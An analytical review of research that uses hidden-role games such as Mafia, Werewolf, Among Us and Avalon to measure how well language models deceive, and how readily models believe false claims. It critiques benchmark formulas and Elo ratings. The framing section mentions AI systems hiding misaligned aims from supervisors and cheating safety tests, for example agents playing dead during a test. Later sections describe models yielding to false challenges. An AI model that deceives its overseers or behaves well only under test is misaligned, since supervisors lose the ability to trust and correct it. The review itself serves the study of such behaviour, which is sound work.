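# Fooling language models and fooling people: what each shows about an AI's skill at deception

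## How games are used to test whether a language model can deceive

Researchers often use party games to test whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can deceive. They give the model a secret role and let it talk. They usually choose a hidden-role game, in which a secret minority knows who belongs to it, the majority does not, and the minority wins by staying unidentified. The best known is Mafia, also called Werewolf. These games suit experimenters because the rules give the model a reason to mislead, and because every game ends with a winner, so researchers can score the model without grading its lies.

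In most of these experiments the other players are language models too, which makes the score hard to interpret. A high score may mean that the deceiver (the player or speaker who tries to make others believe something false) is skilled. It may also mean that the targets (those the deceiver tries to mislead) believe nearly anything they read, or that deceiver and targets share the same errors, since developers train most models in similar ways on similar text.

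This matters to safety researchers because they fear that an AI system whose aims its developers would not accept would have to hide those aims from the people who build and supervise it, for instance by behaving well whenever it was under test. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count cheating on safety tests among the ways people could lose control of AI systems. In one of their examples, which involved no language, simulated agents learned to play dead during a test meant to remove the fast-replicating ones. Werewolf offers an inexpensive and harmless way to study this kind of deception. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives that as one purpose of the public Werewolf leaderboard that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle. Playing a werewolf tests a model's ability to deceive, and playing a villager tests its ability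 to notice manipulation. However, the villagers on the leaderboard are other models, not the human supervisors that a system with hidden aims would have to deceive.

### The games

Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, devised Mafia in the 1980s. Versions differ in size and in special roles. With ten players, two of them mafiosi, a round goes like this:

1. Before the first round, a moderator deals out secret roles. The two mafiosi learn each other's identity. The eight villagers learn only their own role.
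2. At night the villagers close their eyes and the mafiosi silently agree on a victim. If the game has a detective, that player points at someone and the moderator signals whether the person is a mafioso.
3. In the morning the moderator announces who died. The survivors argue about who did it, and the mafiosi join in as though they were villagers.
4. Everyone votes. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and in many versions the moderator reveals that player's role.

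Then night falls again. The villagers win once they have voted out both mafiosi, and the mafiosi win once they make up half of the remaining players. When models play, software acts as the moderator. It sends each model the rules, its role and the conversation so far, and prompts it for a message or a vote.

Avalon replaces the killings with quests. The players vote on whom to send, and a traitor in the party can secretly make the quest fail. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are from the start but has to hint at their identities, because the traitors can still win at the end by identifying him.

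In Secret Hitler, an elected president draws three policy cards, discards one face down and hands the other two to a chancellor, who enacts one. Eleven of the seventeen cards are fascist, so a fascist who enacts a fascist policy can blame the draw, and an honest liberal sometimes has to say the same thing.

Among Us adds physical movement. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version inside the video game Minecraft. Six crewmates carry out tasks while two imposters try to kill them unseen. Players can talk only in meetings, where much of the lying is about who was where.

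In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers, bargain in private and then move simultaneously. The game has no hidden roles, so any deception is about what a player intends to do next. Cicero, a system Meta built for the game, played it against people.

### Deception, falsehood and winning

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on what the speaker thinks. On the traditional account, a liar must believe that a statement is false and intend the listener to accept it, but philosophers disagree about whether language models believe or intend anything. People can more easily agree on what happens in the target's mind, so this section uses "deceive" to mean causing a false belief.

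Deceiving people is different from telling them falsehoods, since they may not believe a false statement and a true one can mislead them. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes a game of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran the evil team and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran the good one. The evil leader posed as an Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil, and truthfully accused one of its own teammates of being evil. The good team executed the teammate, later confirmed that the accusation was true, trusted the leader for the rest of the game, and lost.

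A player's role is a poor guide to whether the player is lying. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Werewolf games among models. They did not label any statement a lie, because a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, instead defined everything a mafioso says in a game of Mafia as a lie. This makes lies easy to count, but it includes true statements, such as a mafioso's accurate summary of yesterday's vote.

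Winning a game does not necessarily show that a model deceived anyone. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) prints a game of Mini-Mafia, its four-player version of Mafia, in which the detective correctly announces that a player called Bob is the mafioso. The undecided villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, replies that it is leaning toward believing the detective, but then votes the detective out, and Bob wins. Whether Bob deceived anyone is unclear, because the villager's last public words favored the detective. When Ahn and colleagues restricted the imposters in their game to what they could see from where they stood, the imposters killed nobody in ten games but still won one, because under the rules imposters win when time runs out.

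### Models against models

Researchers can test for deception in four ways. They can have only models play the game (all-model play), have models and people play together (mixed play), ask a reader to guess who was lying from the transcript of a finished game (transcript judging), or measure what a person believes or chooses before and after hearing from a model.

Games played only by models cost the least to run, and *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) is an early example. The players are locked in a house with four rooms and must find a key to get out. One of them is a killer who looks like everyone else and can murder any player in the same room, but anyone else in the room will see it. After a murder, each survivor makes one statement, then all of them vote at once on whom to banish. The innocent players win by escaping or by banishing the killer. O'Gara ran the game with OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada,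 GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

O'Gara compared games with and without discussion to measure its effect. When GPT-3 Curie played every part, the group banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 43% and 32%. Discussion therefore helped the innocent players on balance, the opposite of what we would expect if the killer's lies had dominated it.

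The averages combine two opposite effects of discussion. Players who had not seen the murder became better at naming the killer, since witnesses could tell them who it was. Players who had seen it could learn nothing new, and among Curie's eyewitnesses the share voting for the killer fell from 82% to 70%. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring deception, because their prompt identified the killer, yet some of them voted for somebody else after hearing the killer's denial. The drop is not conclusive, since Curie was a weak model and several extra statements in its prompt might have confused it regardless of their content. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses voted correctly every time, with or without discussion.

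O'Gara also paired different models as killer and as innocents. In 18 of 24 comparisons where the same model played the innocents, the more advanced killer was less likely to be banished, and O'Gara concluded that more capable models deceive better. But the banishment rate also depended on which model played the innocents. The group banished the same GPT-3.5 killer in 12% of games when Curie played the innocents and in 46% when GPT-4 did.

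Later benchmarks keep this arrangement with newer models. In 2026 Patel ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A gap of that size means that Astra would be expected to win about 92% of games between the two. Mini-Mafia, from 2025, is much shorter, with a single day of discussion and one vote. Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games of it among ten models and fitted a formula that scores each model separately as deceiver, truth-teller and detector.

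Developers can also train models on such games. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the results of three social games raised its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B from 33% to 81%. On three games it had not trained on, the rate rose from 39% to 54%. The larger gain on the familiar games suggests that some of what a model learns this way applies only to those games, and some may apply only to particular opponents.

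Games played only by language models produce large numbers of recorded votes and victories, under rules that anyone can rerun, but they provide no data about people. O'Gara recognized this gap and put a version of the game online so that the public could play against GPT-3.5. He also promised a follow-up study on whether models can deceive people.

### Tests that involve people

In mixed games, the model plays with people and can try to deceive them. Kao and colleagues describe an earlier Werewolf study, by Xu and colleagues, that put people and model agents in the same games and compared how often each won. They object that the players spoke in fixed turns, which may suit a model better than a person used to interrupting. More generally, a group vote has many causes. A model in the mafia can win because the human villagers quarrelled with each other, or because a villager that was also a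 model voted badly. To learn whether a particular person believed a particular lie, the experimenter has to look at individual votes, or stop the game and ask. Werewolf players also know that someone in the game is lying, whereas a supervisor reading a routine report from an AI system has had no such warning.

In transcript judging, a model or a person reads a finished game without having played in it, which avoids the cost of recruiting human players for every new model. Kao and colleagues had GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia against itself and took 28 games that people had played under similar rules. They removed the announcements of roles and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafiosi in each game, given the transcript up to a certain day. It named at least one correctly in 52.27% of its readings of the model games and 58.62% of those of the human games, compared with roughly 38% and 40% for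 random guessing. They conclude that the models deceived more effectively than the people did.

A gap of six percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion. Chance alone could easily produce it, since there were only 111 readings of model games and 87 of human ones, many of them of the same game on successive days. On the fourth day, with very few games left, the gap was reversed. The two sets of transcripts also look very different, because the models averaged 110 words per message and the people averaged 6.

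Even a large and clean difference would not show that the players made the same mistakes as the judge, which cannot question anybody and has nothing at stake. A correct guess also does not show that the judge has spotted a lie. When Cui and colleagues gave five models single statements from Werewolf games, the models told wolves from villagers 61% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Nobody had checked whether the statements were true, so these scores show that the models picked up on a way of talking that goes with the role.

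The remaining method fits the definition of deception most closely. An experimenter asks a person how likely a claim is, or has them make a choice, then lets a model argue for the false answer and asks again. A comparison group that talks to an honest model, or to none, shows how much the answers would have changed anyway. This method measures the change in belief directly instead of inferring it from a vote. But it leaves out most of the game, since the model usually has no secret identity to protect over several days and no group of listeners comparing notes. The experimenter also normally picks the falsehood, just as the rules of the games assign the role of deceiver. All four methods therefore test whether a model can deceive when told to, and leave open whether it would do so unasked.

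Comparing a win rate from one study with a belief change from another can't show whether models or people are easier to deceive, because the studies also differ in their deceivers, rules and conversation length. A crossed design avoids this problem by having the same deceivers face both models and people under the same rules. It can test whether a given deceiver succeeds more often against models than against people, and whether the deceivers rank in the same order against both. Both tests are needed because a benchmark that uses only model targets could overstate how often each deceiver would fool people but still rank the deceivers correctly, or it could get the average success rate right but the ranking wrong.

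O'Gara's grid has four killers down the side and four kinds of innocent player across the top, which is half of a crossed design. Adding a fifth column in which people played the innocents would complete it.

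## What a success rate against model opponents measures

The success of O'Gara's killers depended on who played the innocents, so a success rate describes a pairing of deceiver and target. To measure the deceiver's share of that success, an experimenter has to separate each player's contribution to the result. Mini-Mafia is simple enough that Costa and Vicente could do this with a one-line formula. The formula predicts games between models fairly well, but it has no terms for two things that could make a model easier to fool than a person.

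### Mini-Mafia and its formula

One player is the mafioso, one is the detective and two are villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills a randomly chosen villager during the night, and the detective investigates the mafioso and so learns who that is before the day begins. The three survivors hold two rounds of discussion, with at most 200 characters per message, and then vote on whom to arrest without seeing each other's votes. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the surviving villager, who doesn't know their roles, decides the outcome. The mafioso wins if the group arrests anyone else.

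Costa and Vicente describe each model with three numbers, one for each role:

- *m*, deception: how convincing the model is as a mafioso pretending to be innocent.
- *d*, disclosure: how effectively the model, as detective, gets the truth across.
- *v*, detection: how strongly the model, as villager, responds to the gap between the other two.

Let p be the probability that the mafioso wins. The formula predicts the logit of p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit is zero when p is one half and positive when the mafioso is more likely to win than lose. Costa and Vicente start from three axioms:

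1. The logit depends on v and on the difference m − d, but not on m and d separately.
2. If m = d, the villager votes at random, so p = 1/2.
3. If v = 0, the villager also votes at random, so p = 1/2.

Write x for m − d. The first axiom makes the logit some function f(v, x). For small v and x, a second-order expansion approximates it:

f(v, x) ≈ c₀ + c₁v + c₂x + c₃v² + c₄vx + c₅x²

By the second axiom, f must be zero whenever x = 0, whatever v is, so c₀, c₁ and c₃ are all zero. By the third, f must be zero whenever v = 0, so c₂ and c₅ are zero too. Only c₄vx remains. Choosing the units of v so that c₄ = 1 gives

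logit(p) = v(m − d)

Suppose that m − d = 1, so the mafioso is one unit better than the detective. The mafioso wins 55% of the time if the villager has v = 0.2, 73% if v = 1, and 88% if v = 2, even though the mafioso and the detective are the same in all three cases.

The name "detection" for v is a little misleading, because a villager with a high v sides more reliably with the more convincing speaker, which helps the town only if that speaker is the detective. In the example, the mafioso fools the most responsive villager most often. Something similar happened in the actual games. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager overall, but when it played both villager and mafioso and Llama 3.1 8B played the detective, the mafioso won 72 games out of 100. Llama kept its role hidden throughout about 70% of its games as detective. With Claude Opus 4.1 as the detective instead, the mafioso won 3 out of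 100.

The scores are also relative. The predictions stay the same if we add the same amount to every m and d, or if we double every m and d and halve every v. Costa and Vicente fix the scale by setting the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. An m of 1 therefore means one unit better than the average model in the experiment, and we can't infer from it how that average model would do against people.

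### How well the formula fits

The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.1. Ten models in three roles make 1,000 possible line-ups. Costa and Vicente played 140 of these line-ups, 100 times each. Every line-up they played had the same model in at least two of the roles.

To test the formula, Costa and Vicente estimated the models' scores from 112 line-ups, predicted the win rates in the other 28, and repeated this with different splits until they had predicted every line-up once. They measured the error with a Brier score, here the average squared difference between predicted and observed win rates. The formula's Brier score was 0.0073, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8.5 percentage points. This score was 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 they give for predicting 50% every time. But their published win counts imply that predicting 50% would have scored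 about 0.052. The 0.0312 is close to the score for always predicting the mafioso's average win rate, 35%, so the formula probably beat a harder baseline than the paper states.

The test covered 140 of the 1,000 possible line-ups and none of the 720 with three different models. The largest errors came where the formula predicted that the mafioso would usually win, because the gap m − d is large there and the expansion is least accurate. The deception scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their 800-word instructions with about a dozen words, the models' new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5.

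The villager nevertheless made a large difference. As villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 50.6%, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5 Mini played both mafioso and detective, the mafioso won 2 games out of 100 against a Grok 3 Mini villager and 30 against a Claude Sonnet 4 villager. GPT-5 Mini would therefore have seemed a much better deceiver to a researcher who tested it only on Claude Sonnet 4 than to one who tested it only on Grok 3 Mini.

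### Two missing terms

Some targets may tend to believe whatever a speaker tells them. Researchers can measure this tendency by giving models false claims and counting how many they accept. A target may also share a blind spot with the deceiver. The formula has no term for either, and its second and third axioms rule them out, since a villager with a constant bias would not vote at random when m = d or when v = 0.

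The following extension, which is not Costa and Vicente's, adds both:

logit(p) = v(m − d) + b + s

Here b is the target's lean towards the deceiver's side, however good or bad the deceiver's case. The other new term, s, is the advantage the deceiver gets from a blind spot it shares with the target. It depends on both players, whereas m, d, v and b each describe a single player. Costa and Vicente propose a term of the same form as b for a different bias, a constant that depends on the mafioso's name, because players called Bob won 56.0% of their games and players called Diana won 53.8%.

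In Mini-Mafia, the effects of general credulity partly cancel out, because a villager who believes everything hears both a false denial and a true accusation. The remaining part of b might reflect a reluctance to arrest someone on one player's word. Credulity would have its full effect in a conversation where no honest speaker contradicts the deceiver.

An invented example shows how s can reverse a ranking. Let d = 0.5, v = 1 and b = 0 for every target, and compare two deceivers:

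| Deceiver | m | s with models | s with people | Wins against models | Wins against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 71% | 52.5% |

For A, the logit is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 against both models and people. For B, it is 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9 against models but 0.1 against people. A benchmark with only model targets would rank B first, so using it to judge which deceiver is more dangerous to people would give the wrong answer.

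A lean towards belief distorts the ranking less. If B had no shared blind spot and every model had b = 1, A would win 82% of games against models and B 75%. Both figures would greatly overestimate success against people, but they would still correctly rank A above B.

Running more games between models would not reveal the mistake about B. If every model has the same blind spot for B's lies, it raises B's win rate against all of them, just as greater skill would. Someone who fitted the original formula would give B an m of 1.4, and the formula would then correctly predict B's win rate against any of those models. To separate m from s, an experimenter needs a target without the blind spot, such as a person.

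If models have different blind spots, the effects should show up in games played only by models. The published Mini-Mafia results allow a rough check of the simplest case, where the deceiver and the target are the same model. In twenty comparisons, the villager and detective stay the same while the mafioso is a copy of one or the other. Copies of the villager won about two percentage points less often on average than copies of the detective. That difference could easily be chance, so models do not seem especially easy for their own copies to fool in this game. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) found some sign of the opposite in Among Us, where impostors had more trouble deceiving other models than deceiving copies of themselves.

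The Mini-Mafia results also contain reversals like the one between A and B. When GPT-4.1 Mini played both villager and detective, Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 games out of 100 as mafioso and Grok 3 Mini won 47. When Mistral 7B played both, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 and Grok 3 Mini won 59. With so many pairs to compare and only 100 games in each line-up, a few reversals of this size would appear by chance.

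### Why Elo ratings have the same problem

Many leaderboards report Elo ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, calculated a "Deception Elo" for 18 models from 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. Every model starts at 1500. An impostor's expected chance of winning, E, depends on its own rating Rᵢ and the average rating of the crewmates, R_c:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400))

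After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. For example, E is 64% for an impostor rated 1600 against crewmates who average 1500, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses.

The logit of E is proportional to Rᵢ − R_c, so Elo resembles the Mini-Mafia formula but is simpler, with one number for the deceiver, one for its opponents, and no terms for v, b or s. If all the crewmates share a weakness, impostors that exploit it gain points as though they were generally more deceptive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their ratings that frontier and reasoning models are much better than other models at deception but no better at detecting it. Their evidence for the claim about deception is success against model crewmates.

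Elo ratings also depend on which players are in the pool. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe the methods behind the Google DeepMind and Kaggle leaderboard. They fitted ratings to 31,472 Werewolf games among eight models and set the lowest rating, GPT-5 mini's, to 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 151. No people played, so the ratings don't show how a person would compare with the models.

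Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also point out that Elo mixes a model's skill with the advantages of the roles it happens to receive, so their main ranking compares models role by role. This is an improvement, but a model's win rate as a werewolf is still an average over games against model villagers. It also depends on the rules. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight parts, the werewolves won 27% of games under the standard rules. With the same model still playing every part, they won 43% after the designers changed the speaking order, the handling of tied votes and the doctor's powers.

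Mirakhor tested whether such ratings measure deception, using 8,718 games of Among Us and 21 models. Before and after each meeting, players estimated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score was the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it, so a crewmate whose estimate fell from 40% to 30% contributed 0.10. Crewmates' ratings correlated strongly with the accuracy of their suspicions (r = 0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their deception scores (r = 0.22), and more strongly with a measure that combined kills and survival (r = 0.47). The pattern was similar under Elo and two other rating systems. In games where each model played against copies of itself, discussion on average made crewmates more suspicious of the impostors for all 21 models.

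A correlation of 0.22 across only about twenty models is too uncertain to rule out a moderate link between rating and deception. Mirakhor's software also checked players' claims about where they had been and flagged the lies it found to the listeners, which must have made deceiving them harder than in an ordinary game. Still, the result suggests that an impostor can earn a high "deception" rating mainly by killing efficiently and staying alive.

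Elo also cannot represent non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it gives each player only one number. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions the video game StarCraft II as another. If three models formed such a cycle and each beat the next 70% of the time, Elo would rate them equally and wrongly predict a 50% win rate for every match. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that Elo settles on a unique set of ratings even when its assumptions fail, so a leaderboard does not prove that the players have a real order. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes extended systems that can represent cycles by giving each player more than one number.

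According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Elo's prediction error can rise very quickly as near-copies of existing players enter the pool. This could matter for language models, since developers release them in families. The Werewolf ranking included eight models, two from each of four companies.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in their full set of Werewolf games. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each, so a small experiment can produce cycles by chance. Their poker results are less orderly. GPT-5 mini finished last of ten models but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so a model's overall rank may be a poor guide to how it does against a particular opponent.

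The lack of cycles in Werewolf is good evidence that those eight models have a consistent order when they play each other, but not that the order would hold against human targets. The invented deceivers A and B form no cycle either, yet their order reverses when the targets are people instead of models.

### Speakers and judges in human lie detection

Psychologists have asked whether the success of a lie between people depends more on the speaker or on the judge. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 247 samples of people who judged whether strangers were telling the truth, in real time and without special aids. After correcting for random error in the judges' scores, they found that judges differed very little in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how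 inclined they were to believe others. The largest influence on the outcome was the speaker's credibility, meaning how honest the person seemed whether lying or not.

In terms of the extended formula, these human judges had nearly the same v and differed more in b, while the speakers mattered most. The model villagers in Mini-Mafia varied far more, with 35 percentage points between the best and the worst. The choice of model targets therefore matters a great deal when testing a deceiver's skill, while the choice of human targets matters little if people are as uniform in games as they were in Bond and DePaulo's samples.

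The two kinds of test are not closely matched, however. Bond and DePaulo's judges had no detective offering them evidence, and people may differ more when they have to weigh two conflicting accounts. Many of the judges could also see or hear the speaker. Face and voice affect how honest a person seems, and a text-only model has neither, so credibility could vary less between models than between people.

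## How readily language models believe false claims

The language models of 2023 came close to believing anything, but more recent ones range from far more trusting than people to far more suspicious. Changing the prompt can move the same model a long way along that range. When a model believes almost anything, the term b in the extended formula is large, and fooling the model is weak evidence of skill at deception.

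### Separating credulity from sensitivity

A target that accepts many lies may simply accept many claims of every kind. To find out, an experimenter has to present true claims as well as false ones and record two shares:

- *H*, the share of true claims that the target accepts.
- *F*, the share of false claims that the target accepts.

Psychologists analyse such yes-or-no judgments with signal detection theory. Suppose that each claim gives the target some impression of honesty, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. The curve for true claims has the same width as the curve for false ones but sits d′ standard deviations higher. The target accepts a claim when the impression exceeds a threshold k, measured from the middle of the curve for false claims. Then

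F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. It follows that

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures sensitivity, and it is zero for a target that accepts true and false claims equally often. The other quantity, c = k − d′/2, measures credulity. It is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, and is negative when the target leans towards belief and positive when the target leans towards disbelief.

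An invented case shows why the two need separate measures:

| Target | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 57.5% |
| Person | 65% | 55% | 0.26 | −0.26 | 55% |

The model falls for lies much more often than the person does, but it is better at telling lies from truths. If it raised its threshold for accepting claims until it accepted only 55% of the false ones, as the person does, it would still accept 82% of the true ones.

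Very credulous targets also make it harder to tell better deceivers from worse ones with a benchmark. Suppose one deceiver's lies seem half a standard deviation more honest than another's. A target that accepts 55% of the weaker deceiver's lies would accept 73% of the stronger one's, a gap of 18 percentage points. A target that accepts 95% of the weaker deceiver's lies would accept 98% of the stronger one's, a gap of 3 points.

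### How often people believe lies

People are barely better than chance at telling honest statements from lies. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models make nearly 1,000 judgments of whether a statement was honest. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time and judged 59% to 64% of the statements to be true, a figure psychologists call the truth bias. Since about half of the statements were lies, these figures imply that people accepted roughly 60% of the lies.

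According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), police officers and other experts are no better than anyone else at detecting lies, although structured interviews and scoring methods can raise accuracy to about 70%.

The psychologist Timothy Levine uses his truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe what they are told. Most of what people tell each other is honest, so believing it is usually right and saves effort. People start to doubt only when something prompts them to, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Levine's essay *Automated Trust* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, begins with students who used references that did not exist.

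Werewolf players know that someone is lying, so the theory implies that people are more suspicious in the game than at work. The same may be true of models.

### Models compared with people

The models in Markowitz and Hancock's study, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, accepted 67% to 99% of the statements as true. They accepted 67% when the prompt correctly told them that half of the statements were lies. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports that these models caught about 1% of the lies after a neutral question, 5% after a prompt that mentioned possible deception, and 45% after the prompt that said half were lies.

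Barkett and colleagues then tested newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half written by real guests and half by people who had invented their stay. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, accepted an average of 59% of the reviews as genuine, while other models accepted 71%. The figure for reasoning models is within the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people, though those people judged different statements.

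These averages hide very large differences between models. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested the same six models on reviews from the same collection and published separate results for genuine and invented reviews, from which we can calculate d′ and c:

| Model | Genuine reviews accepted | Invented reviews accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
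| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 0.97 | −1.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 56% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73% | 55% | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53% | 50% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| OpenAI o3 | 74% | 27% | 1.26 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 20% | 0.61 | +0.53 |

GPT-4.1 resembles the hypothetical model above. It accepted over four times as many invented reviews as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its d′ was no lower. With 100 reviews of each kind, chance could explain the two models' difference in d′, but not their difference in c. All the d′ values may also be too high, because the reviews have been public since 2011 and the models may have seen them in training.

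All six models date from 2024 or 2025. In the more recent *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgments from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Overall accuracy was 54.6% and truth bias was 58.3%, both close to the usual figures for people.

Every prompt in the experiment contained the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and the 58.3% is an average over all seven, so it does not show that current models are naturally about as trusting as people. The models accepted 88% of the statements with truth-default theory in the prompt, but 32% with the verifiability approach, according to which liars avoid details that someone could check. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% with the least helpful theory to 59% with the most helpful. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding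 when they lacked good evidence, but did not give them better evidence.

### How prompts and context change credulity

Even small changes in wording can greatly affect how often a model believes a claim. When Barkett and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether a reviewer "was lying or telling the truth", it judged 66.5% of the reviews truthful. When they wrote that the text "might be deceptive or truthful" and asked which it was, it judged 29% truthful, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%.

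Whether a model leans towards belief also depends on the kind of statement. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine showed recordings of people to Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies in one experiment but only 19.5% of the truths. It disbelieved four out of five honest people, and its d′ was only about 0.2. But the same model leaned towards belief when the people in the recordings talked about their friends. Giving it a persona, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or its bias.

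Asking a model to reason step by step can reverse its bias towards judging texts truthful. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue in German or English for a given statement, and counted the text as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement. With a simple prompt, models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B judged most of these texts truthful. Step-by-step prompts pushed these smaller models towards calling texts deceptive. The larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed the truth bias whatever the prompt.

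The results were similar in both languages, and none of the prompts made the models much better than chance on these texts. In their explanations, the models often treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty, although the prompt had told them that the writer's intention mattered more. This approach fails when someone argues for a true statement that they don't believe.

A change in credulity can also look like an improvement in lie detection. In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether 2,384 messages from Avalon games between people were honest. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 70% when the prompt included the preceding conversation, and they conclude that the context helps. But 82% of the messages were honest, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 82%. Their figures imply that, without the context, Gemini accepted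 about 30% of honest messages and 26% of deceptive ones. With it, Gemini accepted about 79% and 74%, so it accepted far more messages of both kinds but was hardly better at telling them apart.

A player in a game also faces deceivers who argue back. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how seven models respond to this kind of pressure. A simulated user disputed each model's answers to exam questions, arguing for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. Here H is the share of correct challenges that the model gave in to, and F is the share of incorrect challenges that it gave in to.

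Llama 3.3 70B gave in to at least 96% of both the correct and the incorrect challenges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to at most 25% of the incorrect ones, and their d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of challenge, was between 1.5 and 1.8. In some challenges the user cited a textbook, which was invented if the user was wrong. Five of the seven models gave in to these more readily than to plain disagreement, and four became worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones.

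These values of d′ are not comparable with those for hotel reviews, because a model can rework a mathematics problem to see whether the user is right but cannot check whether a reviewer stayed at the hotel. A model playing a villager in Werewolf is usually in a position closer to that of a model judging hotel reviews. It can check claims about past votes, but not a player's claim to be innocent.

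### Models against human deceivers in Avalon

In Mini-Mafia, model villagers facing model deceivers ranged from chance-level accuracy to 86%. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, tested models against human deceivers. In each six-player game of Avalon, two people played the traitors, and one person and three AI agents played the good side. The games had no special roles such as Merlin, the people were novices, and nobody told them that some players were AI agents. The good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with an agent called GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

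GRAIL is only partly a language model. It works as follows:

1. A factor graph, a network that links related probabilities, estimates how likely each of the other players is to be a traitor. It uses only the membership of quest parties, the votes and the quest results. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games without their conversations, supplies the probabilities.
2. A language model reads the conversation and judges whether the estimate for each player should go up, go down or stay the same.
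3. A fixed rule decides how GRAIL votes. It approves a party only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.
4. The language model writes GRAIL's messages.

A persuasive liar can therefore shift GRAIL's estimates only by a limited amount. In games against model traitors, the agent won 75% of the time even when the factor graph used nothing from the conversation and a small 8-billion-parameter model wrote the messages. Smaller models did much worse when the estimates came from the language model alone. The 67% is poor evidence that a language model can detect human lies, because a component that never processes the lies may be responsible for most of that result. However, the conversation affected GRAIL's estimates more in games against people than in games against models.

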